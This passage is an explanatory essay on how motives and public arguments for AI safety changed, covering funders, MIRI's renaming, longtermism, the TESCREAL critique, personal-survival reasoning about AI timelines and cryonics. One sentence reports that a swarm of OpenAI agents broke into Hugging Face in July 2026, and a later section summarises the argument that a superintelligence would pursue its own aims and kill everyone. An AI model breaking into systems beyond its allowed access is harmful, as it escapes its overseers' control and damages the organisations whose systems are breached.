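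Tallinn's giving also changed. Around 2011 he supported an institute that still hoped to build a Friendly AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he finances, gave about $35 million in 2025, and his current priorities include off-switches, speed limits on AI development and certificates for data centres. There is no sign that his motive changed in between, but AI had become powerful and the companies building it were racing each other.

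Berger changed his mind because of the evidence. He ran Coefficient Giving's work on global health and doubted that AI risk was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought. Each year he half expected AI progress to slow down, but it didn't. Throughout, he was trying to do the most good he could with the money.

The new motive may have mattered more at the start. In 2015, when language models could barely write a paragraph, Open Philanthropy backed AI safety because, as Berger told Smith, it was "a low probability, but a really big outcome". Counting future generations makes that outcome much bigger. Berger also says that Redwood Research, a safety group that received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025, clearly would not exist without philanthropy. OpenAI called on Redwood when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. But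 Thiel, who also hoped for longer lives, was paying for AI safety nine years before Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz and Tuna expanded the work chiefly by giving away far more money than he did.

A donor's other causes are better evidence of motive. Thiel's included research on ageing. Coefficient Giving funds AI safety alongside malaria vaccines, pandemic preparedness and farm animal welfare, including work on shrimp. A selfish donor might fund pandemic prevention but would not fund shrimp welfare. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, lists life sciences alongside AI safety, which is closer to Thiel's combination. These choices show the funder's motives, not those of the researchers it pays, some of whom may well hope to live for ever.

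Research on s-risks is the best indicator of motive. People who work on AI in order to live longer have little reason to take up the idea that a long life is a danger, and deep learning cannot explain the programme because it began in 2013 as an argument about ethics. It has remained small. Its closest equivalent to a large funder is Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit that Althaus and three others founded in 2019, which supports work on AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems and preventing misuse. Macroscopic gave about $30 million to AI safety in 2025, about one-eighteenth of the listed funders' total, and not all of that went to preventing suffering.

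## What changed in the public case for AI safety?

Between about 2010 and 2021, people who argued publicly for AI safety stopped promising very long lives and began to talk about future generations. They still held that humanity's future could be immense. At the Singularity Institute, the presentation changed more than the beliefs did. In the wider movement, the change came mostly from new writers who had come to the subject through charity and philosophy.

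### The complaint of 2010

In August 2010, a mathematics graduate student writing on LessWrong as multifoliaterose published *Existential Risk and Public Relations*. He had met many clever people and wished they would take existential risk more seriously. Most of those who had heard of Yudkowsky did not believe him, and this seemed to make them less willing to think about existential risk at all. Multifoliaterose argued that people keep a rough tally of approval for each subject, so a speaker who sounds absurd on one subject lowers their opinion of everything else he supports.

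His example was a remark by Yudkowsky, not cryonics. Yudkowsky had said that if a meteorite killed him, Michael Vassar would take over "seeing the planet through to safety". Strangers could not check whether Yudkowsky was that important, and the remark sounded like a bid for status. The student concluded that giving money to the institute probably increased existential risk, and he advised donors to wait until its staff spoke more carefully. He understood Vassar to believe that anyone put off by such remarks was too irrational to be worth recruiting, but said he might have misunderstood.

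In the comments, one reader complained that LessWrong kept returning to a few topics, including cryonics and AI, that had little to do with clear thinking. Another replied that cryonics was good practice because it made people examine an idea they would normally dismiss as silly. A third expected somebody to bring up Yudkowsky's remark about "lousy" parents one day and planned to answer that even Yudkowsky sometimes said stupid things.

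Two commenters used sociologists' checklists to judge whether the site was a cult. One counted people who had signed up for cryonics on the advice of Yudkowsky and Hanson as a sign of undue influence. The other answered that most members had not signed up and that readers gave high scores to posts against it. Fewer than 5% of survey respondents had a cryonics contract in 2011, which supports the second commenter.

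Some defenders thought softening the message would do more harm than its strangeness did. One had watched Yudkowsky's online interviews expecting him to dodge the awkward questions, and came to admire him for answering them directly. Another argued that people who think you are mad give no less money than people who have never heard of you, so an organisation might gain by provoking strong opinions on both sides. That may be true of donors, but the institute also needed mathematicians and computer scientists, and a professor who has already dismissed a subject is harder to recruit than one who has never encountered it.

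A more serious criticism was that the institute's trouble went beyond its image. One commenter wrote that scientists who study epidemics have a better reputation because their ideas have survived criticism from reviewers and government funders. If that was right, new wording would achieve little unless the institute also worked with AI researchers.

In February 2014 multifoliaterose added a note to his post. He wrote that he still thought his concerns had been legitimate, but that he had been working from a somewhat unrepresentative picture of the institute and his criticisms no longer applied. By then the institute had a new name, website and director.

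### The sale of the summit and the new name

In December 2012 the institute sold the Singularity Summit, its best-known public event, to Singularity University (2012), which Ray Kurzweil had co-founded to teach executives and students about new technology. The sale included the institute's brand and web address. Muehlhauser explained that the word "Singularity" had broadened in meaning since 2000. The new owner planned to extend the conference to its own subjects, including medicine, biotechnology and nanotechnology. Singularity University therefore took over most of the technologies that the Extropians had counted on to keep them alive, and the institute continued to work on the dangers of AI.

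The sale obliged the institute to rename itself, but it chose the plain name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) for its own reasons. MIRI explained that researchers had said in its market research that they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan", so it chose a general name like those of university departments and independent research centres. It said its mission "remains the same", to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society. MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) introduced a new website that displayed the institute's research and advisers prominently on the home page. The design was meant to reflect a shift from "movement-building" to technical work.

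Supporters discussed the change on LessWrong under the heading *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, and several were relieved. One found "Singularity" pseudoscientific, and another was glad the new name would not give newcomers "weird initial associations". A third reported that the old name made people in the pub think of Kurzweil. Someone who had mentioned the institute at work said a colleague connected it with a television episode about uploading. But one reader remarked that although the new name sounded technical rather than futuristic, the same people were still doing the same things.

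The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), sent out six weeks before the renaming, supports that reader's view. Kevin Kelly had argued that even a superintelligence could not rush research into extending healthy life indefinitely, because experimenters have to wait for slow processes such as cell metabolism. Michael Anissimov, the institute's media director, replied that a smarter mind could make up the time through better insight and many fast experiments run in parallel. The institute's staff were still defending the hope that superintelligence would defeat ageing, although they no longer led with it.

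They also tried to answer the suspicion that such hopes distorted their forecasts. Researchers at the institute had assembled a database that included 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, and Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala used it to test Kelly's idea that people choose dates within their own lifetimes. They found no such pattern. The institute later attached a warning that the findings rested on an error in the data, so the result is weak evidence against Kelly's idea.

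The newsletter also claimed, inaccurately, that the institute had argued since its founding in 2000 that self-improving AI was an existential risk. In 2000, Yudkowsky wanted to build such an AI as soon as possible, and the danger he most wanted to get ahead of was nanotechnology.

### Rationing strange opinions

Effective altruists had the same worry about their own reputation. *You have a set amount of "Weirdness Points". Spend them wisely* (Wildeford, 2014) gave the best-known advice. Peter Wildeford, then using the surname Hurford, assumed that people will tolerate only so much oddness from one person. Someone who urges friends to give half their income to MIRI, become vegan, arrange to be frozen and support open borders would meet resistance on all four. He guessed that the same person would do better by choosing one of these and being conventional otherwise, down to their clothes.

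In 2014, Wildeford listed Friendly AI with cryonics and "curing death" as strange ideas, so AI safety was not yet seen as more respectable than the others. He suggested that effective altruists might leave AI risk to MIRI and say little about it at 80,000 Hours.

He admitted that his evidence was not strong. Social psychologists use the related term "idiosyncrasy credits" for the idea that a group tolerates more deviation from members who have earned its trust. This suggests that a person's allowance for deviation can grow. Critics similarly argued that sharing one unorthodox belief can make people more willing to listen to others. Some later objected that the advice hurt people who already seemed odd for reasons they could not help, because it taught them that their presence damaged the cause. *Weirdness Points*, a page on Gwern Branwen's website, traces a similar idea to Robin Hanson, who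 advised contrarians to conform in most things and rebel in a few, and whose own unorthodox positions included support for cryonics.

Nobody has shown that the advice caused effective altruists to keep quiet about living longer. They had a separate reason to, because cryonics compared so badly with charity. Either being persuaded by that comparison or only fearing ridicule would have led someone to leave cryonics out of a speech. AI risk sounded just as odd in 2014, but it did well in effective altruists' own comparisons, and 80,000 Hours was recommending it within three years.

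### Why the work matters, before and after

"Why Work Toward the Singularity?", an essay on the Singularity Institute's early website, offered the prospect of "endless growth for every human being" and of life without end. Yudkowsky had used almost the same phrase on the Extropians' mailing list in 1999. The promise was altruistic because it covered everyone, but each reader could also see a personal benefit in it.

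After the renaming, the institute's short descriptions of itself barely mentioned who would benefit from its work. Nate Soares, who became director in June 2015, introduced it to effective altruists as studying "technical problems of long-term AI safety". Its later mission, as quoted on the EA Forum, was to develop formal tools that would make general-purpose AI systems safer and more reliable. A reader could agree with either statement without having any opinion about death or the distant future. When the institute explained whom it wanted to help, as in its 2014 profile for a book on effective altruism, it began with the enormous number of people yet to be born.

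In 2017, 80,000 Hours published a profile of AI risk by Robert Wiblin. He wrote that machines more intelligent than people might well arrive this century, and that they could rapidly bring large improvements in human welfare but could also cause a disaster. He put the chance of a serious catastrophe within a hundred years at between 1% and 10%, and stressed how few people were working to prevent it. "Improvements in human welfare" could include a cure for ageing, but the phrase is not a promise of immortality.

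Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who had co-founded Giving What We Can, made the fullest version of this case in *The Precipice* (2020). He observes that the Earth should remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years, long enough for millions of generations and for an end to disease, poverty and injustice, though he does not list an end to death. He puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity's potential within a century at one in ten, higher than his estimate for any other danger. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), many longtermists, who hold that improving the distant future is a key moral priority, now name AI as the leading existential risk of this century.

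| Text | What a good outcome brings | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Institute's early website (early 2000s) | Endless growth and unlimited life | Every human being |
| Singularity Institute (December 2012) | Human survival, with faster research into longer healthy lives | The human species |
| Mission on the EA Forum (after 2013) | Safer, more reliable AI systems | Not stated |
| 80,000 Hours (2017) | Large, rapid improvements in welfare | Humanity |
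| Ord (2020) | An end to disease, poverty and injustice | Millions of future generations |

Estimates of expected future lives replaced the early promise of unlimited life. Bostrom gave the best-known figure, 10<sup>16</sup> possible future lives on Earth alone, in his 2013 paper "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority". Like Beckstead, he concluded that even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction is worth a great deal.

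Ord needed such numbers much less. A one in ten chance of extinction means an expected 780 million deaths among people alive in 2020, which would make AI a leading problem even for somebody who cared nothing about later generations. He also gave reasons based on the present and on what people owe to their ancestors, but most readers came away with the argument about the future, which depends on the most disputed ethics.

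The scale of the hoped-for future hardly changed. Yudkowsky had imagined his grandparents alive when the last star in the galaxy burned out, and Ord describes descendants who spread among the stars. Ord also kept a hope like Max More's of becoming posthuman, but for the reader's distant descendants rather than the reader. He writes in his last chapter that reaching humanity's full potential would probably mean becoming something beyond today's humanity, and that preserving people forever as they are might waste most of that potential.

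### Belief or presentation?

The institute's veterans mostly kept their beliefs. MIRI described its mission as unchanged, and Yudkowsky went on attacking death in public. From 2010 to 2015 he published *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very popular fan fiction whose hero sets out to abolish death. The institute's December 2012 newsletter introduced a volunteer who had discovered its ideas through the story. As immortality faded from the institute's official pages, its founder was promoting the subject to a far larger audience, so he was probably neither ashamed of it nor losing interest.

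The institute did change its mind about other things. Its staff had come to see superintelligence as a danger and stopped trying to hasten it, and by 2012 they believed they had enough supporters and needed researchers. They would have written differently for mathematicians than for transhumanists even if nobody had been embarrassed. Timelines Wiki credits Muehlhauser's term as director with improving the institute's relations with both AI researchers and effective altruists.

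The new writers, Wiblin and Ord, had made no earlier promises of immortality, and both came to AI from a movement that began with global poverty. Ord was familiar with transhumanist ideas, though. He worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and in 2006 he and Bostrom wrote a paper defending the use of technology to make people more intelligent. His book was long enough to include a case for longer lives, but he chose to argue for something else. Fear of sounding strange is a poor explanation for that choice, since he openly defended the more startling idea that humanity should transform itself.

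### Gebru and Torres's objection

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, read the same history more critically. In a 2024 paper, they treat effective altruism and longtermism as the latest forms of a single tradition, which they call TESCREAL after transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism is close to Extropianism but puts more emphasis on settling space. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces the paper as an explanation of why technology companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people in all areas. Gebru and Torres trace this goal to Anglo-American eugenics, a movement that sought to improve the human stock by controlling who had children.

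They cite historical links to eugenics, such as Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was a leading figure in the British Eugenics Society. They also point to people who belonged to several of the groups. Bostrom wrote for the Extropians' mailing list, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and became longtermism's most influential thinker. In 2023 he apologised for a racist message about intelligence that he had sent to that list in the 1990s. They also cite ideas the groups share, above all a high regard for IQ and a habit of seeing the future as either paradise or apocalypse.

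*Whose Safety?* (2026) applies this to race. It argues that fear of apocalypse drives members of these groups to build powerful AI first, and that the paradise they promise to all humanity leaves out Black and marginalised people. The first claim fits the founders of some AI companies, who presented themselves as the careful ones. It fits Yudkowsky poorly after about 2003, and not at all since he began campaigning for a ban.

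Other critics again point to personal survival as a motive. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023), which describes the dispute between researchers in AI ethics and in alignment, reports the accusation that rich people worry about extinction because it is the only harm from AI likely to affect them. This is hard to reconcile with Torres's main complaint, that longtermists would sacrifice living people for people who do not yet exist. One motive could hardly explain both, though a movement can include people with different motives. The accusation also overlooks that most victims of extinction would live in poor countries, as most of the world's people do.

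The strongest support for continuity is Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe. His 2013 paper includes both extinction and "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. A peaceful, contented civilisation that chose to stop inventing things and lasted for a million years would qualify. Few people outside these circles would call that a catastrophe, but an Extropian readily would have. Anyone who uses the term "existential risk" in Bostrom's full sense has accepted part of the older movement's idea of what humanity is for.

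### Replies to the objection

Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, accepts some of this. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it costs lives. But both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will shape the future more than almost anything else, and that minds descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose disagreements would seem minor to a medieval peasant who had never heard of elections, so the label can help an outsider follow the argument.

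Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding all of them. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to be uploaded. Globaïa's summary describes the paper's claim more narrowly, as being about the ideologies behind the race to build AGI and not the opinions of every adherent. This narrower claim is easier to defend, but it explains less about effective altruists, most of whom were not building AI and whose largest funder gave 88% of its money to other causes between 2017 and 2024.

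Brennan also thinks the quarrel is really about facts. Someone who expects AI to threaten extinction within 30 years will worry about AI, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change, whatever either thinks about future generations. This holds only if the risk is large. At Ord's estimate of one in ten, concern for people alive now is reason enough to act, and so is concern for future generations. If the true figure were one in 100,000, the expected deaths among people now alive would be about 78,000, fewer than malaria kills in two months, while the expected loss of future lives, on Bostrom's count, would still be 100 billion. The case for AI safety would then depend entirely on the philosophy that Torres attacks. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* concludes that doubts about the danger from AI make poverty and global health relatively more attractive causes.

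Gebru and Torres have good grounds for saying that the longtermists got their picture of the future from the Extropians, through people who knew each other. Their case is weaker if they mean that the later writers pursued the same aims. Max More wanted an unlimited life for himself and his contemporaries, and distrusted anyone who would slow technology down for the common good. Ord asked his contemporaries to accept slower progress for the sake of people they would never meet. Brennan, defending the movement against its critics, still lists immortality, with an exclamation mark, among the things its members hope technology will provide, and treats it as something that readers of a magazine about effective altruism's concerns would take for granted.

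## Did personal survival return as a motive when advanced AI looked close?

Personal survival came back as an argument after 2022. Some people warn readers that AI may kill them and their families, while others promise that it will cure the diseases that would otherwise kill them. It is much less clear that survival has come back as a reason to work on AI safety, because one researcher can do so little to change the overall danger that a purely selfish person would gain far more from a healthy diet or a cryonics contract.

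### Why a nearer date changed the argument

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated when AI would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She put the chance at 10% by 2031 and 50% by 2052. A reader aged 30 in 2020 would be 62 in 2052, and Yudkowsky and others expected the change sooner. The Extropians had also expected the Singularity within their lifetimes, but they mostly looked forward to it. Readers in the 2020s had more reason to fear such a change, and they could worry about it without any view about distant generations.

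In July 2022, a 23-year-old man in Britain, writing under a pseudonym, estimated his own chance of dying because of AI. He combined Cotra's dates with an estimate by Joseph Carlsmith, also of Open Philanthropy, which he read as a 7.9% chance that advanced AI would end in existential catastrophe. That gave him a 3.7% chance of dying because of AI by 2052, against 5.3% from everything else. If he died by then, there was a 41% chance that AI would be the cause. He wanted to show that AI safety was not an abstract cause for people who worried about the year 30,000.

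Neel Nanda, who had just joined the AI company Anthropic as a safety researcher, argued in *Simplify EA pitches to “holy shit, x-risk”* (2022) that effective altruists should stop opening with moral philosophy. He thought it was enough to claim that AI had at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime and that an engineered pandemic had at least a 0.1% chance. His own estimate for AI was 10% to 20%. Because both claims sound strange to newcomers, he wanted to spend the conversation on them rather than on whether future people count equally. He valued living people well above those in the distant future, and found that this made almost no difference to what he worked on.

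However, he did not claim that fear for his life drove him. He wrote that it can be hard to feel strongly about reducing unlikely disasters, and that he was more easily motivated by intellectual satisfaction and the company of people who respected the work.

Scott Alexander (2022) made the same case more bluntly a few weeks later in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*. He pointed out that AI might kill anyone under about 50 and "everyone you know". He thought that people who cared about the far future would rarely disagree about what to fund with those who thought carefully about the next century. To make them disagree, he had to invent a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives, so someone who counts only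 living people would be indifferent, while someone who also counts the unborn would try to prevent the war. Alexander doubted that anybody would ever face such a choice.

The heads of the leading AI labs adopted similar language. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It did not mention future generations.

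### MacAskill's warning

Some effective altruists thought the new pitch left out too much. One reader told Nanda that newcomers need to believe that somebody has a plan to make the problem better, as well as that it is important, and that many people in the field think careless work makes it worse. Another noticed that Nanda accepted that people could reasonably prefer to fight poverty or factory farming. If they can, a recruiter who wants to show that AI is the most important cause may still need the argument about the future.

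In his reply to Alexander, William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher whose book *What We Owe the Future* brought longtermism to a wide audience that summer, doubted that survival was the better slogan. Polling by the research group Rethink Priorities had found that the public responded well to messages about children and grandchildren, and that, of about ten risks, people were least keen for the government to prepare for AI.

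MacAskill also wanted people to promote their goals and not just the means to them. People who are told to eat less meat for their health may replace beef with chicken, which causes more animals to suffer. Similarly, he warned, people who hear only that AI matters enormously to them might notice that it could bring them "a digital immortality of bliss". If they thought the danger small by comparison, they would want AI sooner. He added that this view was already common in Silicon Valley.

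### What one frightened person can do

The young man in Britain saw that fear of AI is a good reason to want somebody to prevent the danger, but a poor reason to do the work oneself. He compared AI safety with climate change, where one person's efforts barely change his own prospects, and said that his calculation probably did not justify the work on selfish grounds. He cared about other people, and he thought the figure might make the danger feel real.

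In *AKA My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk* (2023), another pseudonymous writer, an American born in 2001, estimated their own chances of dying because of AI and of living to see the end of ageing. The writer took the date of human-level AI from Metaculus, a forecasting site whose median was then about 2034, and assumed that if humanity survived, it had an 80% chance of eventually ending ageing, after an average wait of five years. Simulations gave a 10% chance of dying before the AI arrived, a 35% chance of dying because of it and a 43% chance of living to see the end of ageing. In almost all the remaining simulations, people survived AI but never ended ageing. With later dates for human-level AI and a lower estimate of the danger, the chance of dying because of AI fell to between 1% and 4% for most people.

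The author then asked whether someone with these odds should try to hurry AI along, and compared the options.

| What one person might do | Effect on that person's own chances |
|---|---|
| Work on AI safety | At least a few in a million more likely to survive AI |
| Live healthily and avoid dangerous activities | About one percentage point more likely to reach it |
| Arrange brain preservation | Possible revival after dying too early |
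| Help to delay AI | Less likely to die because of AI, more likely to die before it |
| Help to hasten AI | More likely to die because of AI, less likely to die before it |

The author concluded that safety work and healthy living were better choices than acceleration, even for most selfish people. The figures are guesses, but if "a few in a million" means three, a career in AI safety would protect the researcher about as much as giving up three days of skiing, since each day carries roughly a one-in-a-million risk of death. Living carefully would do about 3,000 times as much. But the same career would save about 24,000 of the people now alive, on average, so someone who cares about living people has a strong reason to do the work, while an egoist has almost none.

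A person who expected to change everyone's odds by several percentage points would be an exception. Yudkowsky sounded as if he might be one when he spoke of seeing the planet through to safety, and the head of a leading laboratory might be one too.

Olle Häggström, who was 58, had the second possibility in mind when he wrote in 2026 that Amodei had more influence than almost anyone on whether Häggström would live to 65 or die in an AI catastrophe first. A Swedish man of that age has about a 5% chance of dying from ordinary causes before 65, so AI would be the greater threat if its chance of killing him by then were any higher. But Häggström is a poor example of someone motivated by his own survival. He also cares about later generations, and a man near 60 who wanted only to live as long as possible would have more reason than a young one to hurry AI development.

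### The book that told everyone they would die

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers who train an AI by present methods cannot choose its goals, so a superintelligence built this way would pursue aims of its own and kill everyone in the process. The title is addressed to people alive now, as was much of what Yudkowsky had written since 2023. In a *Time* article from 2023 calling for a worldwide halt, he wrote that his partner's young daughter had lost a tooth, and that he and his partner feared she would never grow up.

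The authors still held the old hopes. In the book's online supplement, *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they call themselves technophiles and say that rushing to build superintelligence would ruin "these hopeful dreams" and kill people who deserve life and happiness. *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* responds to people who want superintelligence for its cures. The authors write that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying, or their families, whether they would endanger their families and countrymen for a possible cure. They urge readers who care about people today to speed up other methods instead.

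In 2000 Yudkowsky argued against delaying advanced AI because people then living would die in the meantime, and he thought waiting gained nothing. He still wants to save the living, but he no longer makes this argument because he now thinks everyone will die unless people wait. His 2023 article considered one exception to a ban, for AI trained only on problems in biology and medicine and never on text from the internet, though he would have dropped it if it complicated matters.

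Bostrom replied to the book's title that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", only more slowly. He noted that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. The two sides therefore share more of the Extropians' ambition than their slogans suggest, but disagree about when pursuing it would be safe.

Other safety advocates disliked the book's tone. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, moderates think that caution preserves access to universities, industry and government, while MIRI thinks that the public is tired of careful messages and ready to act on a plain one. Alexander believes that both sides are sincere and notes that each also considers its own message better publicity. So the book's blunt talk of death reflects what its authors believe, but it also suits their audience, since few voters will oppose a data centre for the sake of 10<sup>16</sup>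 possible descendants.

### Laboratory heads promise cures

The companies building AI revived the promise of very long lives, which the Singularity Institute had removed from its official pages. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicted that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five or ten. He expected it to prevent or treat nearly all infectious disease, eliminate most cancer and perhaps double the human lifespan to about 150. He suggested that medicine might then advance fast enough for most people now alive to live as long as they wanted, though he said that biology might not allow it.

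Amodei avoided sounding like an Extropian. He warned that talk of uploaded minds and space exploration makes people take such claims less seriously, because it assumes a subculture's idea of a desirable future without saying so. The institute's supporters had said much the same about the word "Singularity". In his essay, Amodei describes a lifespan similar to the one Max More hoped for, but in the language of public health.

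Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize for using AI to predict the shapes of proteins, told *60 Minutes* in 2025 that the end of all disease might be within reach in about a decade. Altman said in January 2025, at the White House launch of the Stargate data-centre project, that AI would lead to cures at an unprecedented rate. He has also put $180 million of his own money towards this aim by investing in Retro Biosciences.

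Researchers who study longevity are more sceptical. The demographer S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues reported in *Nature Aging* in 2024 that gains in life expectancy had slowed since 1990 in the countries where people live longest. They thought it implausible that people would live radically longer this century unless medicine could slow ageing. Amodei expects AI to achieve exactly that, so their data cannot refute his forecast, but nothing in the record supports it yet.

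Their own survival gives the heads of the laboratories little reason to hurry. Altman and Amodei are in their early forties, when an American man has roughly a 0.3% chance of dying in the next year. By the method used earlier for a one-year delay, a selfish man of that age should wait if waiting cut a 20% risk of extinction by more than about 0.2 percentage points. For everyone alive, the threshold is 0.5 points. A wish to live for centuries would therefore make these men slightly more patient than concern for the world's population would. Profit, prestige and fear of competitors explain their haste better.

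Amodei's father died of an illness in 2006, a few years before a new treatment made most cases curable. In a 2025 profile by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, Amodei said it angered him when people called him a doomer who wanted to slow things down, because his father might have lived if the cure had come sooner.

In September 2026, Amodei nevertheless called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking for an extra year or two. If superintelligence would otherwise end most deaths, a two-year delay would mean about 120 million more deaths. But in 2025 he had put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%. If that meant everyone's death, a year's delay would be worthwhile for people alive today as long as it cut the risk from 25% to 24.5% or lower. Amodei's request for more time is therefore consistent with his hopes for medicine and his concern for living patients.

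### The lives a pause would cost

Matthew Barnett, who in 2020 had asked how ending ageing would affect the distant future, now cites longer lives as a reason to develop AI faster. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) wants AI sooner mainly because of what it could do for the billions of people alive today. He also has a stake in faster AI development as a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work.

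He argues that people can predict very little about the far future. Experts disagree about what a housing policy will do in 20 years, and nobody would accept a devastating war because of its calculated benefits over the next billion years. He thinks AI policy should meet the same standard, which makes its effects on living people the main consideration.

Barnett then challenges the claim that extinction is worse than any number of ordinary deaths. He argues that if a large asteroid sterilised the Earth, no civilisation would ever spread from it, whereas machines that killed everyone would remain and might settle space themselves. He calls this a catastrophe of replacement, an absolute disaster for eight billion people but not the loss of the whole future. Yudkowsky had been willing to accept such a replacement in 1998.

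A reader, Charlie Guthmann, objected that his values would not disappear when he died. He would still prefer that the beings who inherited the universe did not suffer horribly, and he thought a machine that had wiped out humanity would probably make worse use of its resources than he would. Barnett replies to others who doubt the value of an AI civilisation that delay would have to change the far future permanently, not just postpone the takeover.

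Much of his case rests on a symmetry. An AI able to kill everyone would have to be extraordinarily capable, and the same abilities could cure ageing. He gives two examples of how he would weigh the danger against the benefit:

- He would delay AI by one year to cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. At current rates this would cost some 60 million lives and save 800 million on average.
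- He would not delay it by ten years to cut the risk by one point, which would save about 80 million. He says the wait would cost nearly a billion lives. Today's death rate gives about 620 million, which is still far more than the delay would save.

Neither case is close. A ten-year delay would break even for living people if it cut the risk by roughly six or seven percentage points, so most of the dispute is about whether a delay could do that. Barnett thinks it could not, and that the danger is very small anyway. People made aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia safer by using them widely and fixing what went wrong, and he believes AI is improving the same way. The comparison fails if the first serious failure kills everybody, since nobody would be left to correct it. Another reader, titotal, replied that if people learn by adapting to a technology, learning will be harder when the technology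 changes faster.

Other readers hoped to get the medicine without the danger by speeding up specialised programs, such as those that predict protein shapes, and slowing down general ones. Barnett doubts this would work. He points out that more money for medical research in 1925 would not have given hospitals MRI scanners, because the scanners needed a whole industry to supply liquid helium. He expects a cure for ageing to need the same broad progress, which he thinks only general AI could speed up enough. He also thinks the same qualities make such systems both useful and dangerous. If he is right, the exception Yudkowsky once considered for biology would save far fewer lives than its supporters hope.

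### Is the cost of waiting a taboo?

Others had made the case for speed in more personal terms. In *Do not miss the cutoff for immortality*, a newcomer to LessWrong asks readers to imagine 14 billion years of growing complexity leading up to this moment, and then missing immortality by 200 years, or 20, or a single day. The appeal resembles Yudkowsky's writing at 17.

*Saying the quiet part out loud* (2023) describes its writer's wish to balance caution and recklessness so that AI arrives at the last possible moment before the writer and the people closest to them die. The writer admitted that this meant gambling the whole future of civilisation on one person's "meagre preferences". It would also set the generations against each other, since the last possible moment depends on a person's age. An American woman of 25 can expect to live over 50 more years, but if she also wants to save her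 60-year-old father, AI has to arrive within about 20.

A commenter on Bostrom's 2026 paper claimed that LessWrong has a major taboo against pointing out that a pause would harm billions of living people, including the site's readers and their parents. The commenter is almost certainly Barnett, since the arguments and the figure of 10<sup>23</sup> future lives match his. One reader replied that many members dread losing their families and children to AI, and that this affects them more than any abstract idea of the far future. Another denied that a pause would do any harm, arguing that failing to help patients is different from injuring them, since nobody sues a scientist for retiring a year before finding a cure. The first commenter answered that a government that forbids the research is more like someone holding a gun to a surgeon's head.

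LessWrong members seem uncomfortable with the subject, but "taboo" is too strong a word. The American who calculated a 43% chance of seeing the end of ageing used a pseudonym because many trusted friends advised against publishing under a real name. The phrase "the quiet part" also implies that people are thinking something they would rather not say. However, Yudkowsky, who founded the site, published the objection himself in 2000 and answered it in 2025, and Bostrom posted his paper there, where readers discussed it at length.

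### Cryonics as insurance against bad timing

The Extropians' reason for buying cryonics, that they might die just before the Singularity, still applies. Cryonics has become more attractive in one respect, because a shorter wait gives a provider less time to fail. At the 1% yearly failure rate assumed earlier for illustration, a patient preserved in 2026 would have a 79% chance of still being in storage in 2050, but a 4% chance in 2350.

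A writer whom Nectome hired to promote brain preservation has made the fullest case for it as a hedge, in an essay on LessWrong. He argues that if AI soon cures everything, most young people will be fine without preservation, but his 90-year-old grandmother may die just before the cures arrive. If AI progress stalls, preservation is about as valuable as it was before. In the less clear futures between these, he values having a plan. He says that his own preservation arrangements let him stop worrying about old age and burdensome diets and think about AI instead.

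The fourth possibility is that AI kills everyone. The writer concedes that the people in storage would then die too, and that anyone who can significantly reduce that danger with the money a preservation contract costs should do so first, though he says hardly anyone can. He also thinks that if preservation were normal, fewer people would see superintelligence as their only hope and want to rush it. Bostrom had agreed that better preservation would justify a longer wait.

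Cryonics is a small hedge for a young person. On the 2023 model, someone born in 2001 has a 10% chance of dying before human-level AI arrives. Humanity then has about a 61% chance of surviving its arrival, and the median LessWrong reader gives revival a 10% chance if there is no catastrophe. Multiplied together, these chances add 0.6 percentage points to that person's chance of a very long life, which is still about 2,000 times the three millionths that a career in safety research would add. Anyone who took up AI safety purely to live longer should have bought a cryonics contract first, and most of the field probably has not.

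In practice the benefit for the young is smaller still. Accidents are the leading cause of death among Americans under 45, and preservation teams are least likely to reach accident victims in time. An 80-year-old dying slowly is much easier to reach in time, and is also more likely to die before the Singularity.

Nectome's method depends on advanced technology even more than Alcor's does. Its staff pump an aldehyde, a chemical fixative, through the brain, which locks the proteins in place but rules out reviving the patient simply by warming. The writer says patients could survive a long power failure or the company's collapse, because a fixed brain would keep at temperatures found in Arctic permafrost. Other providers include Tomorrow Bio in Berlin, which freezes people much as Alcor does and had almost 700 members in 2025, and Sparks Brain Preservation in Oregon, which also uses chemical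 fixation.

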